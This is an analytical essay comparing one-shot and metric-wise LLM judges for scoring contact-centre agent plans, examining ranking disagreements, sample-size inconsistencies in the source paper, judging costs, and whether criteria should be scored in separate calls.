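Other systems already divide the work this way. *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, runs a program on each plan before execution. The program checks that the steps are numbered correctly, that no step depends on itself or a later one, and that the plan uses only permitted agents. It also returns a list of errors that can be used to repair the plan. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark for plans that divide work among several agents, uses rules to check the plan's structure and a language model to judge whether the plan covers the goal, whether the order of steps is plausible, and whether any subtasks are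 near-duplicates.

In the contact-centre evaluator, format is the metric best suited to checking with code. A short program can parse the JSON and check that the placeholders in each instruction match the step's dependency list. Only recognising when an instruction refers to the manager's question requires some understanding of language.

Code could do part of the work for three other criteria:

- **Dependencies:** It can find every mismatch between a dependency list and the placeholders. It can't tell that a step needs an earlier result if the planner left out both.
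- **Redundancy:** It can find unused steps by starting at the final step and following the dependencies backwards. In the refund plan, step 4 leads to steps 2 and 3, which both lead to step 1, so every step is used. Recognising a repeated filter in different words requires a reader.
- **Tool-usage completeness:** It can find identical instructions to different tools in the reference plan, but a language model may have to recognise reworded versions in the plan under evaluation.

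A program could count the listed phrases for executability, but the prompt also requires the judge to look for similar ones. Alignment and query adherence depend entirely on meaning.

A program gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model turns judging criteria into programs, which then run locally without further model calls. Individual programs can be noisy, though, so this approach suits exact rules better than questions of meaning.

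### The cost of seven calls

Scoring plans from fourteen planners with two prompts on all 500 test queries would take 14,000 calls with the one-shot evaluator and 98,000 with the metric-wise one.

The difference in cost is probably much smaller. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares separate calls for each criterion with one call for the whole rubric. Separate calls cost 1.82 times as much with Luna as the judge and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek. This is probably mainly because a judge has to write about every criterion in either case, and output accounts for much of the cost. Providers also charge less for text that recurs from one prompt to the next.

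The single call in that comparison uses an all-in-one prompt that returns a score for every criterion. This differs from the one-shot evaluator, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Moving the format check to code would save one of the seven calls, but the other six criteria would still need a language model for at least some plans.

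## Where the two verdicts diverge

The two evaluators ranked the same planners quite differently, even though they used the same judge model. The table gives the results for the prompt with ordinary examples.

| Planner | One-shot: plans in the top two tiers | One-shot: "Acceptable" or better | Metric-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49.75% (1st) | 80.20% | 74.06 (13th) |
| GPT-4o | 41.12% (2nd) | 82.74% | 82.82 (2nd) |
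| GPT-4o mini | 31.98% (3rd) | 71.57% | 82.78 (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.46% (4th) | 72.59% | 82.06 (7th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.95% (5th) | 74.11% | 77.98 (9th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.81% (6th) | 62.44% | 82.50 (5th) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.80% (joint 7th) | 69.04% | 83.33 (1st) |
| Nova Pro | 19.80% (joint 7th) | 59.39% | 82.70 (4th) |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.26% (9th) | 55.33% | 81.11 (8th) |
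| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.24% (10th) | 53.30% | 76.05 (10th) |
| Nova Micro | 15.74% (11th) | 53.81% | 82.07 (6th) |
| Nova Lite | 13.71% (12th) | 47.72% | 75.14 (12th) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.58% (13th) | 26.90% | 75.84 (11th) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00% (14th) | 1.52% | 56.79 (14th) |

Five planners have the same rank under both evaluators. But o3-mini ranks first under the one-shot evaluator and second to last under the metric-wise one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the best metric-wise score, although the one-shot evaluator placed only a fifth of its plans in the top two tiers.

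In *Observe.AI at ACL 2026* (2026), Observe.AI co-founder Jithendra Vepa reports a best metric-wise score of 84.8% alongside a best "exact planning rate" of 49.75%. These numbers are easy to misread because the first is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with revision examples in its prompt, while the second is for o3-mini without them. The "exact planning rate" also includes plans that aren't exact matches, since it counts those rated "Very Good", a rating that starts just above an F1 of 85%.

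### How far apart the rankings are

The rank correlation between the two evaluators is 0.44 for the prompt with ordinary examples and 0.55 for the prompt with revision examples. Both figures can be calculated from Nathan and colleagues' tables, though they don't report them.

With only fourteen planners, a single one can change the result a lot. Removing o3-mini alone raises the 0.44 to 0.73, while removing only Llama 3.2 1B, which both evaluators put last, lowers it to 0.30. Treating the fourteen as a sample of possible planners gives a 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 of roughly −0.1 to 0.8.

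Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the top eight metric-wise scores lie within 2.2 points of one another. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar problem with judges that rate single answers without a reference. These judges give most answers similar scores, so a slight inconsistency matters a lot.

For comparison, the ranking also changes when the evaluator stays the same and the judge model changes. Nathan and colleagues had GPT-5 rescore 50 queries for each planner, using the prompt with ordinary examples, and compared its rankings with Claude Sonnet 4's. The rank correlation was 0.60 for the metric-wise total and 0.52 for the one-shot rating (*p* = 0.059). Among the individual criteria, the correlation ranged from 0.84 for dependencies to 0.35 for tool-usage completeness.

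They conclude that their findings are robust to the choice of judge. That seems too strong for correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, although more queries would probably have raised them. In these results, switching evaluators changed the ranking only a little more than switching judges did, and fourteen planners are too few to establish even that difference. The paper doesn't list GPT-5's scores for each planner, so o3-mini might rank first only when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge.

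### How many queries the percentages rest on

The one-shot percentages fit 197 queries, not the stated 500, and the breakdowns by type of query support this. According to the paper, the test set has 241 objective queries, which ask for something measurable, and 259 subjective ones, which need interpretation. The one-shot percentages for these groups fit 95 and 102 queries, which add up to 197. The percentages for simple and compound queries fit 106 and 91, and those for the two groups split by length of the reference plan fit 141 and 56, which also add up to 197 in each case.

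Another table gives the number of Nova Lite's plans in each tier before and after automatic revision, with totals of 500. These counts also appear to have been scaled up from a total of 197. Twelve of the fourteen equal a whole number multiplied by 500/197 and rounded, and the other two are off by one. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the researchers ran the one-shot evaluator on a subset and reported the results as if for the full set.

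For 197 queries, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points for a share near 50% and ±5.6 for a share near 20%. So o3-mini's 8.6-point lead over GPT-4o could be sampling error. The margin for that difference would be nearly ±10 points if the two models had answered separate sets of queries. It is probably smaller because they answered the same ones, but calculating it would require each query's results. The 30-point gap between o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too large to be sampling error.

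The paper's apparent replication, on 100 queries from a separate public dataset, can't count as independent evidence. Percentages of 100 queries should be whole numbers, yet o3-mini's share in the top two tiers is 51.24%. All six of o3-mini's one-shot percentages in this test are 1.03 times the corresponding ones in the main results. Nearly every other planner shows the same pattern with a slightly different multiplier.

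### Plans that the two rules treat differently

Some disagreement comes directly from the scoring rules. The cases below are made up for illustration, and their scores assume a judge that applies the published rules exactly.

| Plan | F1 | One-shot rating | Metric-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed plan for an unrelated question | 0% | Extremely Bad | 85 |
| Five-step reference plan with a bracket missing | – | Extremely Bad | 96 |
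| One-step reference plan split into two steps | 0% | Extremely Bad | 100 |
| Six-step reference plan with two steps merged | 55% | Bad | 100 |

Suppose a manager asks what customers are unhappy about in long refund calls, and the planner instead fetches last week's calls about late deliveries and searches them for how agents greeted the customer. Both tools suit their instructions, and the format and dependencies are correct, so the metric-wise evaluator deducts all 15 points for query adherence but awards the other 85. Under a strict reading of the same rules, the sensible but slightly flawed two-step draft for the refund query gets 87.5, only 2.5 points more. The scores are this close because, in a weighted sum, high marks for form can offset a complete failure to address the query. The one-shot evaluator finds no matching steps in the irrelevant plan and gives it the lowest rating.

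A five-step plan loses only 4 points for the missing bracket if the judge counts it as one format violation. The actual judge may deduct more. Llama 3.2 1B averaged exactly 0 for format when its prompt included revision examples, and one violation per plan could produce that average only if every plan had a single step. But even if an unparseable plan loses all 20 format points, it can still score 80, which is more than o3-mini's average.

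The split step comes from one of the paper's sample queries, which asks for the average call duration in the last week. A single database step can answer it. A planner might instead fetch the IDs of last week's calls in step 1 and average their durations in step 2, which is slower but gives the same answer. Neither step matches the reference, since the first does only part of the task and the second has a dependency that the reference step lacks. No metric-wise rule justifies a deduction.

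For the merged steps, take a query that asks for a comparison of agents' quality scores for professionalism and for resolution procedures, in unresolved calls where the customer's mood improved. The reference plan has six steps:

1. Fetch the unresolved calls from the database.
2. Search their transcripts for an improvement in mood.
3. Extract the IDs of those calls.
4. Fetch the scores for resolution procedures.
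5. Fetch the scores for professionalism.
6. Compare the two sets of scores.

A planner could reasonably fetch both sets of scores with one database query. The merged step then matches neither of the two steps it replaces, and the comparison step no longer matches because it depends on one earlier step instead of two. Three steps still match between the five-step merged plan and the six-step original, which gives an F1 of 6/11, or about 55%. The metric-wise executability prompt allows up to three key phrases in a database step, and the merged step has two, so the plan can keep all 100 points. A judge that penalized the combined request would deduct 3 points.

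The one-shot verdict is clearly better for the irrelevant plan and too harsh for the split and merged plans. For the plan with the missing bracket, the better verdict depends on whether the software that runs the plan can repair it. Public benchmarks also have trouble with alternative answers. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), some calendar-scheduling tasks in Google's Natural Plan benchmark have several valid solutions but only one labelled answer.

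### The simplest queries

The real results show signs of the same effect. Nathan and colleagues call a query "zero-hop" if no step in its reference plan depends on another, and "one-hop" if there is one layer of dependencies, such as a final step that merges the results of two others. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the planners on average got only 6% of their zero-hop plans into the top two one-shot tiers, compared with 28% of their one-hop plans, even though zero-hop queries should be the easiest. The figures were 7% and 48% for GPT-4o, and 7% and 63% for o3-mini.

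The metric-wise scores hardly register the difference, with averages of 77.2 for zero-hop queries and 79.5 for one-hop queries.

The most likely reason for the drop is that planners add steps that the reference plan doesn't need, such as fetching IDs first or tidying up the answer at the end. With a one-step reference plan, one harmless extra step reduces F1 to 67%. The percentages suggest that there were only 28 zero-hop queries, but the drop appears for every planner except Llama 3.2 1B, which already had no plans in the top tiers. Neither evaluator ran the plans, so it is unclear whether the extra steps would have harmed the answers.

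Only three of Llama 3.2 1B's 197 plans were "Acceptable" or better, yet its metric-wise score was 56.79 out of 100. With revision examples, its total fell to 20.27, and 10.5 of those points were for query adherence. The same plans scored 0 for both format and executability. Under the query-adherence prompt, the judge must ignore format and assume that every step runs perfectly, so a judge can follow its instructions and still add points to a plan that no software could run.

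### Averages and thresholds

The two headline numbers can also differ because the one-shot figure is the share of plans above a threshold, while the metric-wise figure is an average. A planner whose plans are perfect half the time and useless otherwise gets 50% of them into the top two tiers. A planner whose plans all have an F1 of 80% gets none into those tiers but has the higher average.

*From Intent to Execution* (2026) uses a judge to decide both whether each plan matches the reference completely and what share of its steps match, position by position. In the category with the best results, 65% of plans matched completely and the average share of matching steps was 0.805. If every complete match has a step share of 1, the other plans had on average about 44% of their steps right, but they count as failures on the whole-plan measure.

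This could explain o3-mini's position if its plans were a mixture of excellent and terrible. Lowering the threshold tests this. When "Good" plans also count, o3-mini is still first. When "Acceptable" plans count as well, it is second, 2.5 points behind GPT-4o. The correlation with the metric-wise ranking rises only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45 and then 0.48.

A rough average of the one-shot ratings doesn't reconcile the two rankings either. If a plan gets three points for either of the top two tiers, two for "Good", one for "Acceptable" and none below that, o3-mini averages 1.96 and GPT-4o 1.82. o3-mini is first again, and the correlation with the metric-wise ranking is 0.47.

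The threshold explains part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor results. Almost half its plans were rated "Good" or "Acceptable", and a short plan can get one of these ratings because of a single wrong step. Its gap with o3-mini shrinks from 30 points at the highest threshold to 11 at the lowest.

### What remains unexplained about o3-mini

The constructed cases all show how a plan can do badly on the one-shot evaluator and well on the metric-wise one. They don't explain o3-mini, which shows the opposite pattern, and that pattern should hardly be possible. If every step matches the reference plan, then the tools, format, placeholders and dependencies are all correct, and the plan should get nearly full marks on the seven criteria too.

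It is hard to see how both evaluators could have applied their rules faithfully to o3-mini's plans. Excluding tool-usage completeness, which applies to few queries, o3-mini earned 77% of the available metric-wise points. Half its plans were in the top two one-shot tiers, which should average around 95% under the published rules, so the other half would have to average roughly 59%. That is well below the 75% that Llama 3.2 3B earned across all its plans. Yet the one-shot judge rated about 60% of o3-mini's weaker half "Good" or "Acceptable", while it rated only 27% of Llama's plans "Acceptable" or better.

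Format matters more than the choice of weights, since equal weights only raise o3-mini to eleventh. o3-mini is 9.27 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and format accounts for 5.08 of those points and completeness for another 2.19. The one-shot evaluator is supposed to penalise format errors too, since a step with the wrong format or placeholders can't match.

One way to check whether it does is to rank the planners by each criterion separately and correlate those rankings with the one-shot ranking.

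| Criterion | Correlation, ordinary examples | Correlation, revision examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Query adherence | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Dependencies | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Redundancy | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| Step executability | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Format | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Tool-usage completeness | −0.22 | 0.52 |

Each figure is based on fourteen planners, so most of the differences between rows mean little. But the results for alignment, adherence and format are similar under both prompts. Planners that choose suitable tools and answer the question tend to score well with the one-shot evaluator, and format scores seem to make no difference. Removing format from the metric-wise total raises the correlation between the two evaluators from 0.44 to 0.67 for ordinary examples but leaves it at 0.55 for revision examples.

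The one-shot judge probably misses format slips when a step otherwise resembles the reference, while the judge that checks only format catches them. The prompts may have made this worse. As printed, the example plans in both prompts are not valid JSON, because the tool calls lack quotation marks. The judge therefore had to decide each time how strictly to apply the format rule.

This is still a guess, and it doesn't account for o3-mini's low executability score, which also ranked thirteenth. Low executability suggests overloaded steps, and under the one-shot prompt, the judge must reject a step that combines several. Scores for individual plans would settle the question, but Nathan and colleagues left them out of their public dataset. The dataset does include the plans that all fourteen planners wrote for its 200 queries, so other researchers could run both evaluators on them.

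### Types of query and revision examples

Planners generally did better on simple queries than on compound ones under both evaluators. With ordinary examples, 12 of the 14 planners had a larger share of their plans in the top two one-shot tiers on simple queries, and 10 had higher metric-wise scores on them.

The two evaluators seem to disagree about objective and subjective queries. On the one-shot evaluator, nine of the 14 planners got a larger share of their plans into the top two tiers on objective queries, but nine had higher metric-wise scores on subjective ones. Here the threshold does explain the difference. If "Acceptable" plans also count, 13 planners do better on subjective queries on the one-shot evaluator too. GPT-4o mini's share is then 59% for objective queries and 83% for subjective ones. Compared with plans for objective queries, those for subjective queries seem to fall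 slightly short of the reference more often but far short of it less often. With about 100 queries in each group, the margin of error for a single planner is around ±10 points near 50%, so the consistency across planners is better evidence than any one gap.

Revision examples had a similar effect. Under the one-shot evaluator, they increased the share of plans in the top two tiers for six planners, reduced it for five and left it unchanged for three. Only three planners improved under the metric-wise evaluator. At the one-shot evaluator's "Acceptable" threshold, four planners improved and ten got worse, which is close to the metric-wise result.

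The evaluators can still disagree about how much the revision examples help. With the examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 39 to 60 plans, out of 197, in the one-shot evaluator's top two tiers, but gained only 1.5 metric-wise points. A developer using that model would therefore have a strong reason to include the examples based on the one-shot results, but almost no reason based on the metric-wise results. Both sets of results favor leaving the examples out for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lost 11 plans from the top two tiers and 10.8 metric-wise points.

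## One prompt or several: whether judging criteria separately helps

The one-shot judge seems to miss format errors that a judge scoring only format catches, which suggests that a judge does better with one criterion at a time. But the two evaluators differ in their criteria and in how they calculate totals, as well as in the number of prompts, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

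People often conflate three choices when they discuss "decomposed" judging: whether the prompt names the criteria, whether each criterion gets its own call, and whether a formula or the judge produces the overall result.

| Design | Names the criteria | One call per criterion | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rating from 1 to 10 | No | No | Judge chooses |
| One-shot evaluator | Yes | No | Judge chooses |
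| All-in-one prompt | Yes | No | Formula can combine the scores |
| Metric-wise evaluator | Yes | Yes | Formula combines the scores |

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. How finely a rubric divides the criteria does not determine the number of calls, since a judge can answer twenty yes-or-no questions in one call or in twenty.

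### A test on plans

The all-in-one prompt is the natural comparison for the metric-wise evaluator because, in principle, the two differ only in the number of calls. Nathan and colleagues compared them on their 80 validation queries. For each query, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the last three plans in the series of revisions, using either an all-in-one prompt or seven separate prompts, with or without the reference plan. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which its scores agreed with human annotators' ranking of the plans on the same criterion.

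| Criterion | All-in-one, no reference | Separate, no reference | All-in-one, with reference | Separate, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 62.74 | 96.00 | 67.81 | 97.30 |
| Format | 39.21 | 93.46 | 53.85 | 94.02 |
| Step executability | 58.36 | 72.55 | 60.24 | 79.43 |
| Query adherence | 39.84 | 75.82 | 47.52 | 85.42 |
| Redundancy | 53.00 | 85.63 | 56.33 | 88.85 |
| Tool-prompt alignment | 49.02 | 65.36 | 52.94 | 81.29 |
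| Tool-usage completeness | 11.76 | 60.13 | 42.79 | 94.12 |

Separate prompts did better in all 14 comparisons, by 14 to 54 points. Average agreement rose from 45% to 78% without a reference plan and from 54% to 89% with one, so separating the prompts helped much more than adding the reference plan. With separate prompts and a reference plan, GPT-5's agreement ranged from 66% for executability to 99% for format. GPT-5 wasn't tested with the all-in-one prompt, so the effect of separation is known for only one judge.

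The measure behind these numbers, "relaxed triplet agreement", is weak because it counts ties as correct. If people put three plans in the order *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*, the judge's scores only have to satisfy the same inequalities. A judge that gave every plan full marks would therefore score 100%, which is higher than anything in the table.

Under the published rules, the last three plans for the refund query (the draft, its four-step revision and the four-step reference plan) tie on five of the seven criteria. They differ on query adherence, where the reference plan beats the other two, and on tool-usage completeness, where the revision and the reference plan both beat the draft. That makes 17 ties in 21 comparisons (three pairs of plans on seven criteria). For a query like this, a judge gets a high score mainly by not inventing differences, even if it never finds a fault.

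A judge can do worse on this measure because it detects a flaw. Suppose one judge gives the three plans 10, 10 and 10 for completeness, and another gives them 5, 10 and 9. Only the second judge's scores reflect the missing step in the draft. But if tied plans keep their order in the series, the second judge gets one comparison wrong, while the first gets them all right.

This may have favoured the separate prompts. All but one of them only deduct marks for violations, so plans with no detected faults tie at full marks. Nathan and colleagues describe the all-in-one prompt as a request for a score on every criterion, with reasons, but they don't print it. If the judge used a finer scale with that prompt, small and meaningless differences would have counted as errors. The annotators had also been told to consider each criterion in isolation, as the separate prompts do. Seven prompts have room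 for more rules and examples than one, so the two methods may have differed in more than the number of calls.

The sample size is also uncertain. Five of the seven percentages for separate prompts without a reference plan fit a total of 153 comparisons, which is three for each of 51 queries, whereas 80 queries would give 240. But gaps this wide would probably still appear in a smaller sample.

Even with these doubts, the all-in-one prompt did badly. A judge that ordered the plans at random, without ties, would get about half the comparisons right, and the all-in-one averages are no better than that. The 11.76% for completeness is far worse than guessing. Either the judge consistently preferred the wrong plan, or missing scores counted as errors, which is possible because the criterion doesn't apply to most queries. Problems like missing scores aside, a prompt that performs this badly isn't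 fit for use. But the test doesn't show that separate prompts find more real faults. To show that, it would have to count only the pairs in which people ranked one plan above the other, and require the judge to rank them in the same order.

### How criteria blur together

There are good reasons to expect that when a judge scores several criteria in one call, the scores will affect one another. The best known is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every specific score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in ratings of people. Similarly, a judge that rates a plan as well organised might score its choice of tools too high. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses separate calls as its main method partly to avoid this.

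Language models also predict each score from text that includes the scores they have already written, so an early score can anchor later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) tested this by having a judge give a summary four scores in a single output. Summaries that scored above 5 on an earlier attribute averaged much higher on a later one than summaries that scored exactly 5. Some correlation is reasonable, since good summaries tend to be good in several ways, but the effect was large enough to make the scores less accurate. In a second experiment, which varied the position of coherence among the four attributes, the preceding scores influenced the coherence score.

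Separate calls remove this kind of anchoring because the judge never sees its other scores. But the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may be less susceptible to it.

Judges can also confuse the criteria with one another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, clearly defined 11 aspects of text quality and designed 18 ways of altering a text, each aimed at a particular aspect. A judge that kept the aspects apart would lower only the relevant scores, but the models they tested often failed to do this.

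Judging each criterion in a separate prompt won't necessarily help. A judge that misunderstands "redundancy" will still misunderstand it, and the contact-centre definitions of format and dependencies will still overlap.

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a judge can stick to one dimension when the prompt asks only about that dimension. It uses pairs of assistant replies in which the first is better overall but the second is better on one dimension, such as helpfulness. Each judge compared the replies overall, then on that dimension alone. The "reversal rate" is the share of cases in which the judge switched to the second reply, out of those in which it had correctly preferred the first overall.

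Across eight open models, the rate ranged from 82.5% to 97.4%. In each of four pairs of related models, it was higher for the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Judges can therefore mostly set overall quality aside when told to. In the remaining 3% to 18% of cases, they may have relied on their overall impression or misjudged the dimension. The test shows that separate prompts can work, but not whether they work better than a single prompt covering several dimensions, because it didn't include one.

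### Changing only the number of calls

A cleaner test keeps the criteria and the format of the judge's answers fixed and changes only how many criteria the judge reads at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran such a test in September 2026 with three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge received the same criterion texts, either together or separately, and returned a separate verdict on every criterion. The texts to be judged came from seven benchmarks with human ratings and included chemistry answers, learners' essays, chatbot replies and conversations, but no plans. Each judge had 5,003 text-criterion pairs to assess.

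The study mainly aimed to compare these judges with "decision models", cheaper systems that choose among fixed answers without writing an explanation. Its conclusions were the same whether the LLM judges took the criteria one at a time or all together. In either case, each decision model did significantly worse than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

This is indirect evidence about the modes, because the conclusions concern a different comparison. Still, if reading the whole rubric at once had lowered the LLM judges' accuracy by 30 points, the decision models should have done much better than the judges, and the results for the two modes would not have been so similar.

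Several differences between the studies could explain why the contact-centre gap was so much larger. The newer study used more recent judges, and most of its criteria ask the judge to choose among a few levels rather than count violations across a list of steps. The judges also had to match the human label, so they couldn't gain by giving everything full marks. An all-in-one prompt with simple criteria and a fixed set of answers may therefore lose much less than the contact-centre result suggests.

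The same study gives a reason not to treat separate scores as independent evidence. On all seven sets of texts with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Seven separate calls to one model all share that model's misconceptions.

### Naming the criteria and adding them up

A prompt can name criteria without asking for a separate score on each. Huang and colleagues had judges follow a written grading scheme before comparing two replies. Schemes prepared in advance for each type of problem did not improve accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, where the changes ranged from −1.4 to 0 points. When the judge also adapted the scheme to each case, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.4 points for all four models shown. These gains are modest, but they suggest that criteria are most useful when they fit the particular task, whereas the seven contact-centre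 criteria are the same for every query.

More detailed instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-answer pairs by accuracy. Prompt design rarely affected how often the judges were right, but detailed prompts could reduce leniency by 28.9 percentage points. If a plan scores 80 with one set of prompts and 70 with another, the second set may have made the judge stricter but no more accurate.

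The effect of how a judge's answers are turned into a total score is easier to isolate. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared two scoring methods on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, with one judge call per reply in each. In one, the judge read a checklist as guidance and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. In the other, it answered yes or no to each of about 13 criteria, and a model's score was its percentage of yes answers.

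Three judges ranked 16 models by overall scores and by yes-or-no answers. The two judges that disagreed most put 7 models in the same position with overall scores and 14 with yes-or-no answers. After the researchers removed about a third of the criteria, all three judges produced the same ranking.

The perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose which criteria to remove by looking at the same judges' verdicts on the same 16 models. With overall scores, the average rank correlation between judges was already 0.986, so most of the original disagreements were probably swaps between models ranked close together. The study also did not measure whether the judges agreed with people.

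It does suggest that a formula makes rankings less dependent on the choice of judge. The contact-centre results weakly support this, since switching judges changed the metric-wise ranking only slightly less than the one-shot ranking.

### Faults that a step-by-step check misses

Dividing a judgment into small checks can make it worse if the checks cover the wrong things. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference answer fully, partly or didn't support a candidate answer. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partly supported.

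Zhang compared four prompts with the same inputs and a similar level of detail. The holistic prompt gave the judge a short rubric and told it not to list individual claims. The second had the judge break the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. The third had it break the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covered them, and the fourth had it do both. All four used a single call, so they differed in what the judge checked, not in the number of calls.

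The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy, in percent, on 400 answers from each of three question-answering datasets.

| What the judge checks | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's claims | 56.50 | 92.75 | 97.75 |
| Whole answer, with a rubric | 72.00 | 99.75 | 96.75 |
| Reference's claims | 93.25 | 99.50 | 97.25 |
| Both sets of claims | 80.25 | 98.75 | 98.00 |

On ASQA, the holistic prompt beat the prompt that checked the candidate's claims by 7.25 to 15.5 points for all four judges tested with both. Half the ASQA answers had been cut down to part of the reference, so every remaining claim could be correct and a judge that checked only those claims would find nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it checked the answer's claims, but 87% when it started from the reference.

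On TruthfulQA, by contrast, checking the candidate's claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic prompt, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions, which contradict the reference instead of leaving something out.

The holistic rubric mentioned completeness, but the main prompt for checking the candidate's claims did not, which complicates the comparison. Zhang tried other wordings, including one that asked about completeness, on a smaller sample of ASQA, and the holistic prompts still did better. The labels mattered more than the wording. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, checking the candidate's claims did better for every judge, so which method is better depends on whether an omission should count as a fault.

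A plan that leaves out a necessary step should usually lose points. But under most of the metric-wise criteria, the judge looks for violations only in the steps that are there. Suppose a query asks for a comparison of agents' scores for professionalism and resolution procedures, and the planner leaves out the step that fetches the professionalism scores. The other five steps can still have the right tools, format and dependencies. Only the query adherence score is certain to fall, and if the judge deducts half the points for that criterion, the plan gets 92.5 out of 100.

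The one-shot evaluator measures recall, so it checks directly for missing steps. Four of the plan's five steps match the six-step reference plan. The final comparison doesn't match because it no longer has the right dependencies. This gives an F1 of 8/11, or 73%, which rates the plan only "Acceptable". That rating seems more accurate for a plan that can't make the comparison the manager asked for.

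### When to separate the criteria

Separate calls make most sense for narrow criteria, such as format and dependencies, that a judge can apply without knowing much about the rest of the evaluation. Errors in these are easy to overlook while reading for meaning, and a favourable impression of the plan is irrelevant to whether a bracket is missing. Code can do many of these checks instead.

Judging criteria separately is riskier when the importance of one fault depends on another. Suppose a manager asks what upset customers in refund calls where their mood got worse, and the first of the plan's four steps queries the database for those calls. The database can't track changes of mood during a call, so the later steps have nothing reliable to work on. The alignment judge deducts 5 points for one bad step out of four. Because the assumptions built into the executability and query-adherence prompts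 rule out any further deduction for that step, an otherwise sound plan gets 95.

Each single-criterion prompt is sensible by itself, but none of them covers whether the plan still works with all its faults combined. A judge that reads everything in one call can consider the faults together, but only by letting its judgment of one criterion affect its judgment of another. The resulting scores look the same as those from a halo effect, where one judgment affects another even though the criteria aren't connected in the plan.

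A reasonable compromise is to group the criteria by what the judge needs to know. Format and dependencies can have their own checks. Tool choice and query adherence belong in one call, where the judge decides whether the plan would still answer the question if an unsuitable step failed. Missing steps should have a separate call, where the judge starts from the query or the reference plan and looks for each required part in the generated plan.

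None of these studies tested that arrangement on plans, but the method of Hu and colleagues could be used to do so. A researcher could take a good plan, damage one thing at a time, and record which scores change. The judge would be mixing up its criteria if a misplaced bracket lowered the score for query adherence, and it would be missing context it needs if an impossible first step left that score unchanged.

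## Reference plans when several plans are good

A reference plan gives a judge some idea of which steps a plan should have, which it needs to identify missing ones. When Nathan and colleagues added the reference to their separate prompts, the judge's agreement with people rose most on tool-usage completeness, partly because the rule for that criterion depends on what the reference contains. Agreement also rose more on tool-prompt alignment and query adherence than on the other four criteria.

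Somebody has to write and check a reference plan for every query, so neither contact-centre evaluator, as designed, can grade a plan for a question that a manager has just asked. A reference is also only one good plan, and a judge that treats it as the only one will mark down good plans that differ from it.

### From draft to reference plan

For the 100 queries that Nathan and colleagues used to write prompts and validate the evaluators, Amazon's Nova Lite wrote a first plan and human annotators improved it one revision at a time. For the 500 test queries, GPT-4o did the revising, as both critic and repairer. As critic, it looked at one step at a time, along with any earlier steps it depended on, and chose from six labels: wrong tool, faulty instruction, too complex, repeated detail, suitable for a second tool, or no change needed. As repairer, it edited the step and then adjusted the later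 ones to keep the numbering and dependencies correct. It went through the whole plan up to four times without running any tools, and stopped early if a full pass changed nothing. Annotators then reviewed the final plan.

The researchers left the manager's query out of the critic's input because they found that the critic was more consistent without it. The critic probably approved the refund plan's mistaken step, which fetches "interactions", because nothing in its input mentioned calls. The repairer did receive the query, but its instructions limited it to the faults that the critic had reported and their knock-on effects, so only the human reviewer was left to notice the wrong word. The critic also missed faults in a validation test on 400 steps, where annotators had found fault with 19 of the 70 steps it labelled as needing no change.

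Nathan and colleagues say that reviewers made minor fixes, if any, to the final plans, but their results make this hard to believe. They used the one-shot evaluator to compare Nova Lite's test plans with the references before and after GPT-4o revised the plans. The share in the top two tiers rose from 13.6% to 22.8%, but 50.8% of the revised plans were still "Bad" or worse, compared with 52.4% of the drafts. If the references were these revised plans with a few words changed, most of them should have matched. Perhaps the reviewers rewrote a lot, the references came from a different run of the process, or small edits lowered the ratings heavily under the strict match rule.

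References made this way can favour the style of the process that made them. For example, when the critic used the label "suitable for a second tool", the repairer had to add a matching step for the other tool, unless the plan already had one. In the refund plan, the repairer added that step and another to merge the results, taking the plan from two steps to four. Using both tools is a defensible convention, since the database and the transcripts overlap. But a planner that sensibly relies on the transcripts alone can't get an F1 above 67% for that query, even if it writes "calls".

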